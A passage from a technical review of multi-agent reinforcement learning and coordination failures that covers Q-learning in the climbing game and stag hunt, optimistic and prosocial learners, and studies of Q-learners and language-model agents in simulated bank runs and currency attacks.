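The comparison somewhat favors the agent that infers intentions, because Mahadew and Shock told it the true noise rate but gave the simpler agent no such help. In a stag hunt, the two kinds of agent performed about equally well, since neither player gains by exploiting a willing partner and it matters less why a partner failed to cooperate. But the collapse happens for a familiar reason. Each agent assumes that its partner reacts by a fixed rule, when the partner is revising that rule. Neither agent's beliefs therefore contain a "grain of truth", meaning that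 neither gives any probability to the strategy its partner actually uses.

Slower learning made the agents more resilient to noise. In shorter trial runs at 10% noise, intention readers that planned five rounds ahead earned 1.93 a round if they revised their model of the partner every 5 rounds, and 2.76 if they revised it every 50. Without noise, agents on the slower schedule earned slightly less, 2.85 against 2.97. Mahadew and Shock suggest that agents might also recover from a spiral if they could forget old evidence or detect that the partner had changed. Such an agent would regain trust sooner after a bad spell, but it would presumably also lose trust sooner after a few unlucky slips.

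## 1998–2026: Reinforcement learners in games of common interest

The players in the last section all modeled their partner in some way, even if only by counting its past actions. Many AI agents have no such model. They keep a score for each of their own actions, and a partner affects them only through the rewards they receive. Researchers have often tested such agents in *games of common interest*, where every agent receives the same payoff, so all prefer the same outcome and none can gain by exploiting a partner. Even so, the agents often fail to reach that outcome.

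### The Q-learning update

After each action, a Q-learner corrects its estimate of what that action is worth by the adaptive learner's rule, with a reward in place of a price. If actions also change the situation the agent faces next, the learner keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*, and counts the value of the state it ends up in as part of the reward:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *u*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

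Here α is the gain, *r* is the reward and *s*′ is the new state. The maximum is over the actions *u* available in *s*′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

A Q-learner on its own finds the correct values if it keeps trying every action and lowers its gain slowly enough. The proof assumes a fixed environment, and a partner who is also learning breaks that assumption. Suppose a hunter's partner hunts stag 90% of the time, so stag is worth 18 on average, and the hunter's estimate is close to that. If the partner then drops to 50%, stag is worth 10. With a gain of 0.1, the hunter's estimate needs about 14 more stag hunts to fall below 12, the value of a hare. During those hunts the partner may change again, partly in response to the hunter.

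Programmers often treat the other agents as part of the environment anyway, because it lets them use methods designed for one agent. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is exactly right if the other agents' behaviour is fixed, but fails when they are all learning at once.

### Does it help to watch the partner?

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared two kinds of Q-learner. *Independent learners* keep scores only for their own actions. *Joint-action learners* observe their partner's actions and keep a score for every combination of actions. They choose an action by weighting these scores according to how often the partner has taken each of its actions, as in fictitious play.

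In a simple game with a payoff of 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, both independent and joint-action learners learned to coordinate. The joint-action learners' extra information made them only slightly faster, a surprisingly small benefit. Even if a joint-action learner has identified the best combination of actions, it still multiplies that payoff by the chance that its partner will choose the required action. The result is close to the average payoff that an independent learner estimates without taking its partner into account.

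### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's best-known example is the climbing game. Both agents receive the payoff shown:

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First agent: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **First agent: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to choose A. Both choosing B is also a Nash equilibrium. At the start of training neither agent knows anything, so both try actions at random. The first agent's estimates then approach the average of each row:

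- A: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
- B: (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 = −7.67
- C: (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 3.67

The second agent's averages are −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Both agents therefore prefer C and settle on a payoff of 5, less than half of what they could get.

They then improve a little. While the first agent keeps choosing C, the second discovers that B yields 6. After the second switches, the first discovers that choosing B too yields 7. They stay there because if one tries A while the other chooses B, both lose 30. Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner almost certainly end up in an equilibrium if they explore less and less over time, but not that it will be the best one. Exploring less also makes each later switch slower.

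The preference for C is an example of *relative overgeneralisation*, in which a learner prefers an action that does tolerably with many partner actions over one that is best with the right partner action. The independent learners' pessimism comes from averaging over the actions of a partner that has not yet learned anything, not from any forecast. Unlike the hot stove effect, it doesn't depend on early bad luck or too few trials, because the averages are accurate and more data from the same partner would confirm them.

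A becomes the better choice for the first agent only when its partner chooses A about 65% of the time, and the same threshold applies to the partner. If the partner chooses A half the time and splits the rest evenly, the first agent averages −2 from A and 2.75 from C.

### Exploration as a cause of failure

Agents that have found a good equilibrium still have to explore for a while in case there is a better one, and their exploration looks like unreliability to the other agents. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, point out that this problem grows quickly with the number of agents. If each of *n* agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ten agents that each explore 5% of the time, that chance is about 40%.

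The ten hunters from the first section, who must all join to catch the stag, can tolerate very little experimentation. If they all prefer the stag but each goes after a hare as an experiment in 6% of rounds, a hunter who joins finds all nine others there only 57% of the time. The stag is then worth 11.5 on average, less than a hare. At 5% it would be worth 12.6, more than a hare, so one extra percentage point of experimenting is enough to make willing hunters learn to hunt hares.

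Exploring less over time removes the noise, but the results are sensitive to timing. Matignon and colleagues ran plain Q-learners 500 times on the climbing game with the best exploration schedule they could find, and the pair learned to choose A together in only 16% of runs. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, two good outcomes give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and the worst mistakes give −100. Claus and Boutilier expected learners to settle almost always on the safe outcome. Matignon and colleagues' tuned Q-learners reached a good one in 97% of runs, but they found that changing a single setting could make the learners fail.

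### Ignoring low rewards

The obvious remedy is to stop averaging. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed optimistic learners, which assume that a low reward was the partner's mistake and disregard it:

new estimate = the larger of the old estimate and the reward

Once the first agent has seen every combination in the climbing game, its estimates are 11 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, however badly its partner played. A second rule handles ties between equally good outcomes by having an agent change its preferred action only when another action's estimate becomes strictly higher. Since both agents receive a record reward at the same moment, they adopt the actions that produced it together.

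This method provably finds the best outcome in games of common interest if rewards are not random. If they are partly random, an optimistic learner overvalues actions that happened to yield a high reward. Suppose that when both agents choose B, they receive 14 or 0 with equal probability, which is still 7 on average. The learner remembers the 14 and permanently prefers B to A. In Matignon and colleagues' tests, randomising this one payoff cut the success rate from 100% to 7%.

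In 2007 the same three researchers had proposed a compromise, *hysteretic* learning, which uses a large gain when a reward is above the estimate and a smaller one when it is below. The ratio between the two gains decides how optimistic the learner is. With a partner who chooses at random, and small gains, the first agent's estimates in the climbing game settle near these values:

| Upward gain ÷ downward gain | A | C |
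|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain Q-learning) | −6.3 | 3.7 |
| 2 | −1.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 5.4 |

A overtakes C when the upward gain is seven times the downward one. The learner still gives low rewards some weight, so an occasional lucky payoff misleads it less than if it ignored them.

*Lenient* learning, which Liviu Panait and colleagues proposed in 2006, makes the learner less optimistic over time. Early in training, most low rewards come from a partner's mistakes, so the learner ignores many of them. It ignores fewer as it gains experience with an action. One simple method is to collect several rewards from an action and count only the highest. In the climbing game, counting the best of two is not enough, because the first agent then averages 2.8 from A and 5.0 from C. With the best of three, it averages 6.6 from A and 5.5 from C. However, the programmer has to tune how quickly leniency and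 exploration decline together, and Matignon and colleagues left lenient learners out of their comparison because they found this too difficult.

They did include a method of their own that blends an action's highest reward with its average reward, and gives the highest more weight the more often it recurs. If 14 turns up only half the time, the learner has a reason to doubt it. The table shows how often each method found the best outcome in the climbing game:

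| Method | Fixed payoffs | One payoff random | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16% | – | – |
| Optimistic | 100% | 7% | – |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Blend of highest and average | 100% | 100% | 58% |

The blending method works only in single-state games like this one. When every payoff is random, an independent learner cannot reliably tell whether a low reward came from bad luck, its partner's exploration or a change in its partner's strategy.

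Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave this family of methods a common mathematical basis. Their learners value an action at:

(1/β) × log(average of e^(β × payoff))

When β is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As β grows, the highest payoffs dominate. For the first agent in the climbing game, facing a random partner, it gives:

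| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| 0.1 | 3.01 | 0.21 | 3.99 |
| 0.2 | 6.03 | 2.61 | 4.26 |
| 1 | 9.90 | 5.90 | 5.22 |

Such a learner is risk-seeking in the economists' sense, since it values a gamble at more than its average payoff. It coordinated more reliably on cooperative benchmarks than ordinary learners and earlier optimistic methods did. But the formula doesn't remove the problem of luck. If the payoff when both agents choose B is either 14 or 0, a learner with β = 1 values B at 12.2 and prefers it to A.

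### Rewarding an agent for its partner's payoff

Another approach changes what the agent wants. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, train an agent on a mixture of its own reward and its partner's:

(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

Here α measures how *prosocial* the agent is, from 0 for a selfish agent to 0.5 for one that weighs both rewards equally. Changing α makes no difference in the climbing game, where both rewards are the same, but it does in a stag hunt, because a hunter who goes after a hare may leave the other with nothing. With the payoffs from the first section, hunting stag is worthwhile for a prosocial hunter if the partner joins with a probability above 0.6 × (1 − α). Weighing both rewards equally lowers this threshold from 0.6 to 0.3.

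Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either player more prosocial enlarges the basin of attraction of the good equilibrium, so changing one player can be enough. In the last section's pair of hunters, the optimist gave up one round before the pessimist would have joined. The pessimist put the chance that its partner would hunt stag at 50%. If it had weighed its partner's payoff equally with its own, it would have hunted stag from the first round and both would have kept doing so. In experiments with pairs of learners, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. The method also worked in grid-world games and in an Atari game that agents learned from the screen image. The prosocial agent can even earn a higher payoff for itself, because the pair ends up in the better equilibrium.

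Coordination is harder in larger groups. When five agents sat on a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial could change the outcome considerably. When each agent interacted with all the others, even several prosocial agents might not help. The same was true in a game like van Huyck's, where the least effort in the group sets everyone's return. In such a game, even a prosocial agent needs to be confident that all the others will match its effort. If each unit of the lowest effort pays everyone 2 and each unit of one's own effort costs 1, a selfish agent in a group of five raises its effort only if each of the other four is at least about 84% likely to match it. An agent that weighs the group's average payoff equally with its own still needs that probability to be about 74%.

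The agent also has to know its partner's rewards, and the game has to resemble a stag hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in more complicated games, an agent that gives too much weight to its partner's rewards may learn behaviour that is bad for itself and for the pair.

### Assuming that partners will play their part

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) addresses games, such as the stag hunt, in which all agents have the same favourite outcome, even if their payoffs from other outcomes differ. If every agent knows that they share a favourite, each can reason that the others will want to do their part to reach it.

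An *actor-critic* method trains an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates how well they will turn out. An ordinary actor in the stag hunt starts with a partner who behaves randomly, so stag earns it 10 on average and hare earns it 12, and it learns to hunt hares. The Pareto Actor-Critic instead values each action as if the partner will make the choice that is best for the agent. Stag is then worth 20 and hare 12, whatever the partner actually does.

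This method is similar to Lauer and Riedmiller's optimism and to an approach Claus and Boutilier tried in 1998, but its critic receives every agent's actions during training. It can therefore learn that two agents who choose B receive an average of 7, even if they sometimes receive 14. The method is optimistic about what partners will do, but it doesn't assume that random rewards will be high. After training, each actor chooses actions using only its own observations.

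The method found the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-player, two-action games of this kind, and in the climbing game with two and three agents. Christianos and colleagues also tested it on longer tasks. In one, agents on a grid had to pick up food together, earning 1 for success and losing 0.6 for a failed attempt. With two agents, the Pareto Actor-Critic and a variant of it scored clearly above zero, while the six standard methods and a Q-learning version of the same idea learned little or nothing. In another task, agents had to push a boulder together and lost points for pushing alone. The Pareto Actor-Critic scored below zero for the first half of training, because its agents kept attempting the joint push despite the penalties, but it ended with the highest score.

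It requires training all the agents together, and the critic has to compare every combination of the others' actions. Ten agents with four actions each have more than a million combinations. The variant avoids comparing them all by considering agents in pairs, but it missed the best outcome in the three-agent climbing game, where the payoff depends on all three agents' actions. In large groups, agents may also never try the successful combination, and optimism can't help them value an outcome they have not seen.

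The assumption is also risky outside training. An agent that always expects its partner to hunt stag gets nothing when paired with a stranger who has learned to hunt hares. Two papers from 2026 recommend caution instead. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* argues for training agents to prepare for a range of plausible deviations by their partners. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* tested moderately risk-averse agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. These agents earned two to three times as much as their partners, which were trained by a different method. This result compares the two cooks with each other, so it is weaker evidence of how much they achieved together.

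The two recommendations are compatible because optimism helps a group that learns together find the best equilibrium, while caution protects an agent whose partners learned something else. A cautious agent still needs a reason to cooperate. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirmed an earlier finding that trained agents tend to choose a non-cooperative option whenever the task allows one. It notes that many cooperative test tasks allow one agent to do everything, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that agents have learned to coordinate.

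### Making the right mistakes

Optimism, prosocial rewards and helpful critics all change how agents value their actions. Another line of research designs the mistakes agents make, because the work on rare mistakes in the last section showed that they determine where a group spends its time in the long run. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework that extends such results to games with many states. A critic learns the long-run value of each combination of actions in each state, and the actors treat those values as the payoffs of a simple game and apply a learning rule from the older literature.

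One such rule is *log-linear learning*. Agents revise their actions one at a time, and each usually picks its best response but sometimes picks a worse action, with a probability that falls steeply as the lost payoff grows. If each point of lost payoff makes a choice ten times less likely, a pair playing the climbing game spends about 99.99% of its time at the best outcome in the long run. But a pair that starts with both agents choosing B needs about 22 million revisions, on average, to reach that outcome.

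The same rule leads hunters in the stag hunt to choose hare. In general, it maximises a *potential*, a single score for the whole group that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever agent switches. In a game of common interest, the shared payoff is such a score. In the stag hunt, the potential can be set at 0 when one hunter goes for the stag alone. That hunter gains 12 by switching to hare, so all-hare has a potential of 12. The other hunter gains only 8 by switching to stag, so all-stag has a potential of 8. The rule therefore selects all-hare, which gives each hunter 12, over all-stag, which would give each 20.

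According to Garrido-Merchán, one point where the analogy with single-agent learning fails is that noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the payoff-dominant one. He also warns about treating a game of common interest as a single-agent problem, which a central planner can do because it chooses everyone's actions at once. The solution gives the highest achievable payoff, but if several combinations of actions achieve it, the solution doesn't determine which one each separate agent will aim for.

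Other learning rules favour the better equilibrium. In one that Zhang, Zardini and their co-authors use in their framework, each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent nearly always repeats its action, while a discontent one picks at random and is more likely to become content after a high reward. As mistakes become rarer, the group spends nearly all its time at the outcome with the highest total payoff, provided that the agents' actions affect one another enough. In the stag hunt, that outcome is all-stag, with a total payoff of 40 against 24.

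*Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) had obtained a similar result with agents that compare each reward with a fading average of past ones. The further an agent's reward falls below this average, the more likely the agent is to experiment. A designer can make the payoff-dominant outcome occur as much of the time as they like by making the adjustments to the average small enough. Under both rules, agents experiment more when they do badly, which favors the payoff-dominant outcome, as it did for the twelve hunters who made more mistakes while hunting hares. Like the log-linear rule, both rules come with guarantees about the long run but not about how long it takes to get there.

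### Exploration and learning speed in social dilemmas

Two studies from 2026 examine how exploration and learning speed affect cooperation in much larger populations. Both use the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting yields a higher payoff in any single round, so their results don't directly apply to coordination games.

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played with its four neighbours. All the agents shared one neural network, trained by a form of Q-learning on everyone's experience. Such sharing is common because it saves data and computing. The more the agents explored early in training, the less they cooperated once learning had stopped. The drop was steepest where the payoffs most favoured defection.

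Training remained stable throughout, but the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting moved closer together as exploration increased, until they were almost equal. Weng and Lee attribute this to the network's inputs, which were only the last actions of the agent and its four neighbours. From these, the network could not distinguish a neighbour's defection early in training, when agents act almost at random, from one late in training, when it reflects what they have learned. When Weng and Lee added two inputs, one for the current level of exploration and one for progress through training, cooperation held steady as exploration increased. Either input alone helped only at some levels of exploration.

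When the agents were divided at random among ten separate networks, cooperation depended less on exploration but was also much lower to begin with, so this is a doubtful remedy. The result is mainly useful as evidence that pooling everyone's experience contributes to the problem.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied 2,500 agents that played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another. Each agent had one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and another of cooperating after the other player defected. After every round of games, it adjusted both in the direction that most increased its own payoff. When all agents learned at the same speed, they ended up constantly defecting. When their speeds varied widely around the same average, nearly all of them ended up returning cooperation and often forgiving defection,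 and payoffs were close to the best possible.

In both cases the agents first stop forgiving. The outcome then depends on how many still return cooperation, because doing so benefits an agent only if its partners do the same often enough. Slow learners have changed less by then, so enough of them still reciprocate to lead the others back to cooperation. The slow optimists in the earlier two-group example saved their project in much the same way. Varied learning rates also allowed cooperation to recover after a disturbance, which Wolfe and Plotkin proved impossible when all agents learn at the same rate. Copies of one program with identical settings would lack this variety unless someone added it.

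## 2024–2026: AI investors in simulated runs and currency attacks

The learners in the last section mostly played games that computer scientists had designed to test them. Since 2024, economists have put similar learners, and language-model agents, into economic models of bank runs and currency attacks. They already know the equilibria of these models, so they can check whether AI agents cause more crises than theory predicts. In a few cases, they can also compare the agents with people.

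### A fund that investors can leave

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in 2026, gave AI agents shares in an imaginary mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty of them always stay. The other 30 choose, all at the same time, whether to redeem their share for 1 or to stay until the fund's investments mature. To pay out 1 in a hurry, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the loss falls on those who stay. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives:

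2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

Here θ, the *fundamental*, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the investments are doing.

| θ | Staying pays, if nobody redeems | Staying pays, if the 29 others redeem | Redemptions at which staying pays only 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 13.3 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 20.0 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 26.7 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 | – |

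Whatever the others do, redeeming is better below 0.5 and staying is better above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77). In between, everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria, as in Diamond and Dybvig's bank, and a run leaves every investor with less than they could have had.

The first group of agents were Q-learners. Each kept its own estimates of the value of redeeming and of staying at each level of θ, without access to the payoff formula. They trained for 500,000 rounds, choosing at random at first and gradually experimenting less.

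By the end of training, all the Q-learners redeemed when θ was below about 0.558 and stayed when it was above. At 0.558, redeeming and staying are worth the same to an investor who expects each of the others to redeem with probability one half. Early in training the others choose more or less at random, so this is probably the same process that led the learners in the climbing game to a mediocre equilibrium. The damage is small here, because the Q-learners redeem unnecessarily only when θ is between 0.5 and 0.558. A Q-learner that was the only active investor switched at about 0.5, so the gap comes from the other investors.

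### Why copies of one language model disagree

The second group was 30 copies of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each copy received the same prompt, which gave the rules, the formula and the value of θ. Each chose once, without seeing the others' choices. Anand and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's output.

The copies all redeemed when θ was below 0.5 and all stayed when it was above the upper limit. Between those values, some redeemed and some stayed. The researchers had another language model read each copy's reasoning and identify the belief that settled its decision. At θ = 0.55, some copies stayed because they assumed the others would see that everyone was better off if all stayed. Some redeemed because they expected the other copies to play safe, thought the other copies were equally likely to stay or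 redeem, or considered only the worst possible outcome. At higher values of θ, more copies expected the others to stay.

The copies disagreed because the rules of the game don't determine which equilibrium to expect, and tiny numerical differences between runs of the model were enough to change its reasoning. Bad arithmetic was not the cause. In a later version of the experiment, the copies calculated how many redemptions an investor could tolerate before staying became a mistake. At θ = 0.55 their average answer was 13.6, against a correct figure of 13.3, and at other values of θ they were almost exactly right.

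The copies therefore miscoordinate, and some of them would always have done better with the other choice. If 10 investors redeem at θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.13 and those 10 have missed out. If 25 redeem, staying pays 0.90 and the five active investors who stayed have lost money. The 30 copies did not act as a bloc, although copies of one program might have been expected to, as in Güth's approach to the stag hunt.

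The language models also had only one attempt, while the Q-learners had half a million rounds to get used to each other. The experiment therefore compares practice with reasoning as well as one kind of program with another. As a next step, Anand and colleagues suggest letting language models play repeatedly.

Wording also affected the results. When the researchers removed every reference to finance and called the choices Action A and Action B, more copies expected the others to cooperate and fewer chose the equivalent of redeeming. Describing the fund in everyday language, without the formula, made no clear difference. The researchers guess that training on human feedback has made language models cautious about money. If so, the copies in the original experiment were partly pessimistic before they considered what the others would do.

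### Default risk and the hot stove effect

In the next experiment, the fund's investments earn the full return of 2 with probability θ. Otherwise, the fund defaults and investors who stayed get nothing. At θ = 0.7, if nobody redeems, an investor who stays gets 1.4 on average, the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should make the same choices. The language models multiplied the payoff by its probability, and their redemptions hardly changed.

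The Q-learners redeemed far more often, even at values of θ where staying is better whatever the others do. They now switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.85.

Suppose a Q-learner has correctly learned that staying is worth 1.4 when θ is 0.7. Its learning rate, or gain, is 0.1, so each default takes a tenth off the estimate:

| Defaults in a row | Estimated value of staying |
|---|---|
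| 0 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.92 |

After four defaults in a row, staying looks worse than redeeming for a certain 1. The chance of four defaults in four rounds is 0.3⁴, or 0.81%, but at this value of θ such a streak takes only about 175 rounds to appear on average. If the 25 values of θ in the experiment come up equally often, each occurs about 20,000 times during training.

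A learner that overvalues staying keeps staying and discovers its mistake, but one that undervalues staying redeems, receives the 1 it expected, and learns nothing more about staying. Jerker Denrell and James March named this bias the *hot stove effect* in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and then avoids cold ones too.

Random experiments can correct the mistake. If a learner whose estimate has dropped to 0.92 tries staying and the fund pays 2, the estimate rises to 1.03 and the learner goes back to staying. This happens often early in training, but the exploration rate is multiplied by 0.99999 every round, falling to 8% halfway through training and 0.7% at the end. Half of the random choices are to redeem, so by the end a learner that has switched to redeeming tries staying only about once in 300 rounds. Defaults are as frequent as before, so estimates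 can still fall too low, but they are rarely corrected.

The learners also affect one another. A default hits everyone who stayed, so many estimates of the value of staying fall together. Once the other 29 investors have all redeemed at θ = 0.7, a successful fund pays the one who stays only 1.31, and staying is worth just 0.92 on average. An estimate that was too low because of bad luck has become correct because the whole group acted on it. The pessimism is self-fulfilling even though the programs don't forecast each other's behavior.

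At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.05 on average even if everyone else redeems, so the low estimate never becomes correct. But a single default lowers an estimate of 1.05 to 0.94, so the learners can end up redeeming when no belief about the others would justify it.

Anand and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the conditions:

- **Smaller losses.** They let a default pay 0.75 instead of nothing, and lowered the payoff from success so that the average stayed the same. The learners then switched to staying at a θ about 0.2 lower, and no longer redeemed where staying was always better. In the example above, it would now take ten defaults in a row to push the estimate below 1, and the chance of that is about six in a million.
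- **Slower learning.** At θ = 0.8, learners at every speed first discovered that staying was better and then began to drift away from it. Fast learners left early, while the slowest were still staying when the simulation ended. Anand and colleagues think that slow learners would leave too, given long enough.
- **A risk in redeeming.** In another version, the fund could run out of money before it had paid everyone who redeemed. This made matters worse, and the switch moved up to about 0.95. Investors who redeem from an emptied fund sometimes get nothing, but those who stay always do.

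The researchers expect that a constant exploration rate would keep the estimates closer to the truth, because the learners would continue to try both actions. They think a constant rate is unrealistic, however, because experimenting with real money is expensive. In this kind of game, each investor who redeems as an experiment also makes staying slightly less attractive to the rest.

### What private signals do to each kind of agent

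In the experiments so far, every investor knew θ exactly. Anand and colleagues then gave each investor a private estimate instead, with an error of up to 0.01 in one version and 0.05 in another. This makes the investors' choice a global game, and theory now predicts a single outcome, in which investors redeem if their estimate is below about 0.572 and stay if it is above.

The language models stopped disagreeing about what to expect. At θ = 0.55 with the larger errors, all 30 copies believed that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cut-off, and they tried to work out where it was. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, mainly because they had seen different numbers. (The theory's average for this case is 21 or 22 redemptions, so the match was not perfect in that round.)

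Vaguer information helped because it gave the copies a starting point for guessing what the others would do. When they knew θ exactly, they had several reasonable ways to guess and no reason to prefer one. A copy with only a private estimate of θ can reason that the others' estimates must be close to its own and that about half of them are probably lower.

But the prompt may have made this easier. It stated how the errors were distributed, much as a textbook would, and some copies identified the problem as a global game. Real investors don't get such a description, and Anand and colleagues expect less agreement when the prompt leaves it out.

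Private estimates had the opposite effect on the Q-learners. The Q-learners stayed close to the theory when the errors in their estimates were small, but redeemed too much when the errors were larger. Suppose θ is 0.6. If everyone can see this, the Q-learners all stay and get 1.20. If their estimates are spread between 0.55 and 0.65, some of them get an estimate at which they have learned to redeem. Ten redemptions reduce the payoff from staying to 1.13, and 20 reduce it to 1. Those who stayed then value staying less, so some of them redeem the next time they get a similar estimate.

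This process stops before the fund is empty. Investors who see high numbers still do well enough by staying, and the group settles with some redeeming and some staying. But when there is default risk and investors share a common view of θ, nearly everyone eventually leaves.

### When the risky action causes the crisis

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, studied two speculators, both Q-learners, that can attack a fixed exchange rate. An attack costs 18 and, if it succeeds, brings in θ, which here stands for the pressure on the currency. If θ is between 0 and 100, the attack succeeds only if both speculators take part. If θ is 100 or more, one is enough. A speculator that doesn't attack gets 0.

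The speculators face another stag hunt. At θ = 30, each earns 12 if both attack, and a lone attacker loses 18. Attacking is worthwhile if the partner is more than 60% likely (18/30) to join in, the same threshold as in the first section. At θ = 36, the threshold is 50%.

Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. In sessions where θ stayed constant, the speculators could learn its effects from experience. They almost always ended up attacking together when θ was well above 36 and rarely did so when it was below 36. Like the fund investors before default risk was introduced, they reached the risk-dominant equilibrium.

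But the safe action plays a different role in the two models:

| | Safe action | Risky action | Result if everyone plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual fund** | Redeem | Stay | A run |
| **Fixed exchange rate** | Don't attack | Attack | No crisis |

A fund investor that is pessimistic about the other investors redeems and helps to cause a run, whereas a speculator that is pessimistic about its partner doesn't attack the currency. More crises therefore indicate more pessimism among the fund's investors but more confidence among Yang's speculators. Two speculators that could profit from an attack but don't dare to make one have failed to coordinate, even though their failure benefits the country whose currency they would have attacked.

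Fast learning and fading exploration can thus make a fund more fragile but a currency more stable. In the fund, they produced runs. When Yang raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 in the currency market, the speculators did not attack until θ reached about 40. When exploration faded very quickly, they hardly attacked at all, because they had learned early on that they lost nothing by holding back. In both markets, the learners settle on the action with a certain payoff, which is withdrawing from the fund or not attacking the currency.

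Yang predicts that AI speculators would attack more often if their training were free and unlimited. At least in this model, cheaper training would therefore be a danger to currencies.

### How Yang's speculators compare with theory and with people

Yang concludes that AI speculators may coordinate on a crisis more readily than people do. Part of the evidence is an experiment by Jeongbin Kim and Thomas Palfrey with a similar game, in which people coordinated about 60% of the time and chose the risky action in about a fifth of those cases, or 12% overall. The comparison is loose because the Q-learners' behaviour depends so strongly on θ. When θ is just below 36, they would attack less often than Kim and Palfrey's participants chose the risky action. Yang also compares the Q-learners with a theoretical benchmark in which the two equilibria are equally likely, but a model with two equilibria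 doesn't assign them probabilities.

A closer comparison comes from experiments in which θ varied and each speculator saw a private signal of it. In theory, less accurate signals should make speculators attack at lower readings, because they have to rely more on what they know about θ in general, and its average of 50 usually makes attacking look attractive. In Yang's main comparison, the Q-learners' thresholds also fell as signals became less accurate, though by less than predicted. In a laboratory experiment by Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino, people instead became more cautious.

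With inaccurate signals, the Q-learners attacked more readily than people but less readily than theory predicts. Yang attributes the gap between the Q-learners and theory to the way they learn. Suppose one Q-learner, Alice, sees a reading at which she should attack according to theory. Her partner, Bob, sees a lower one and holds back, so Alice's attack fails and she lowers her estimate of the payoff from attacking at that reading. After enough failures she stops attacking there, so she doesn't find out if Bob becomes more willing. Some of the gap between the Q-learners and people may come from the design, since the programs saw signals sorted into a limited number of bins and the people saw exact numbers.

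The Q-learners also differed from people when both players saw the same signal. In an experiment by Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels, a shared signal gave people a common point of reference and made their behaviour more predictable, whereas the thresholds of Yang's Q-learners varied more from one session to the next. When signals were noisy, sharing them also made the Q-learners attack less. A regulator who publishes information in such a market might see fewer crises but find it harder to predict when one will come.

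Yang also replaced the signals with random numbers unrelated to θ. When each speculator saw its own random number, the pair sometimes learned to attack at low numbers and hold back at high ones. This is an error, since one speculator's private number carries no information about the currency or what the other speculator will do.

When both speculators saw the same random number, they attacked regardless of its value. Yang counts this as coordination on a sunspot, but in a sunspot equilibrium behavior changes with the sunspot, and theirs didn't. With θ averaging 50 and an attack costing 18, attacking every time is the best response to a partner who does the same. Yang's experiments therefore show that Q-learners can mistake noise for information, but they are weak evidence that Q-learners will use a shared irrelevant signal to decide when to attack.

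### Depositors who read each other's posts

In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated depositors who can see others panic, unlike the fund's investors and Yang's speculators, who chose simultaneously. Each depositor is a copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model. In every round, it reads about the state of its bank, whether its deposit is insured, how many depositors withdrew in the last round and what its contacts have posted. It then withdraws or stays, and can also write a post.

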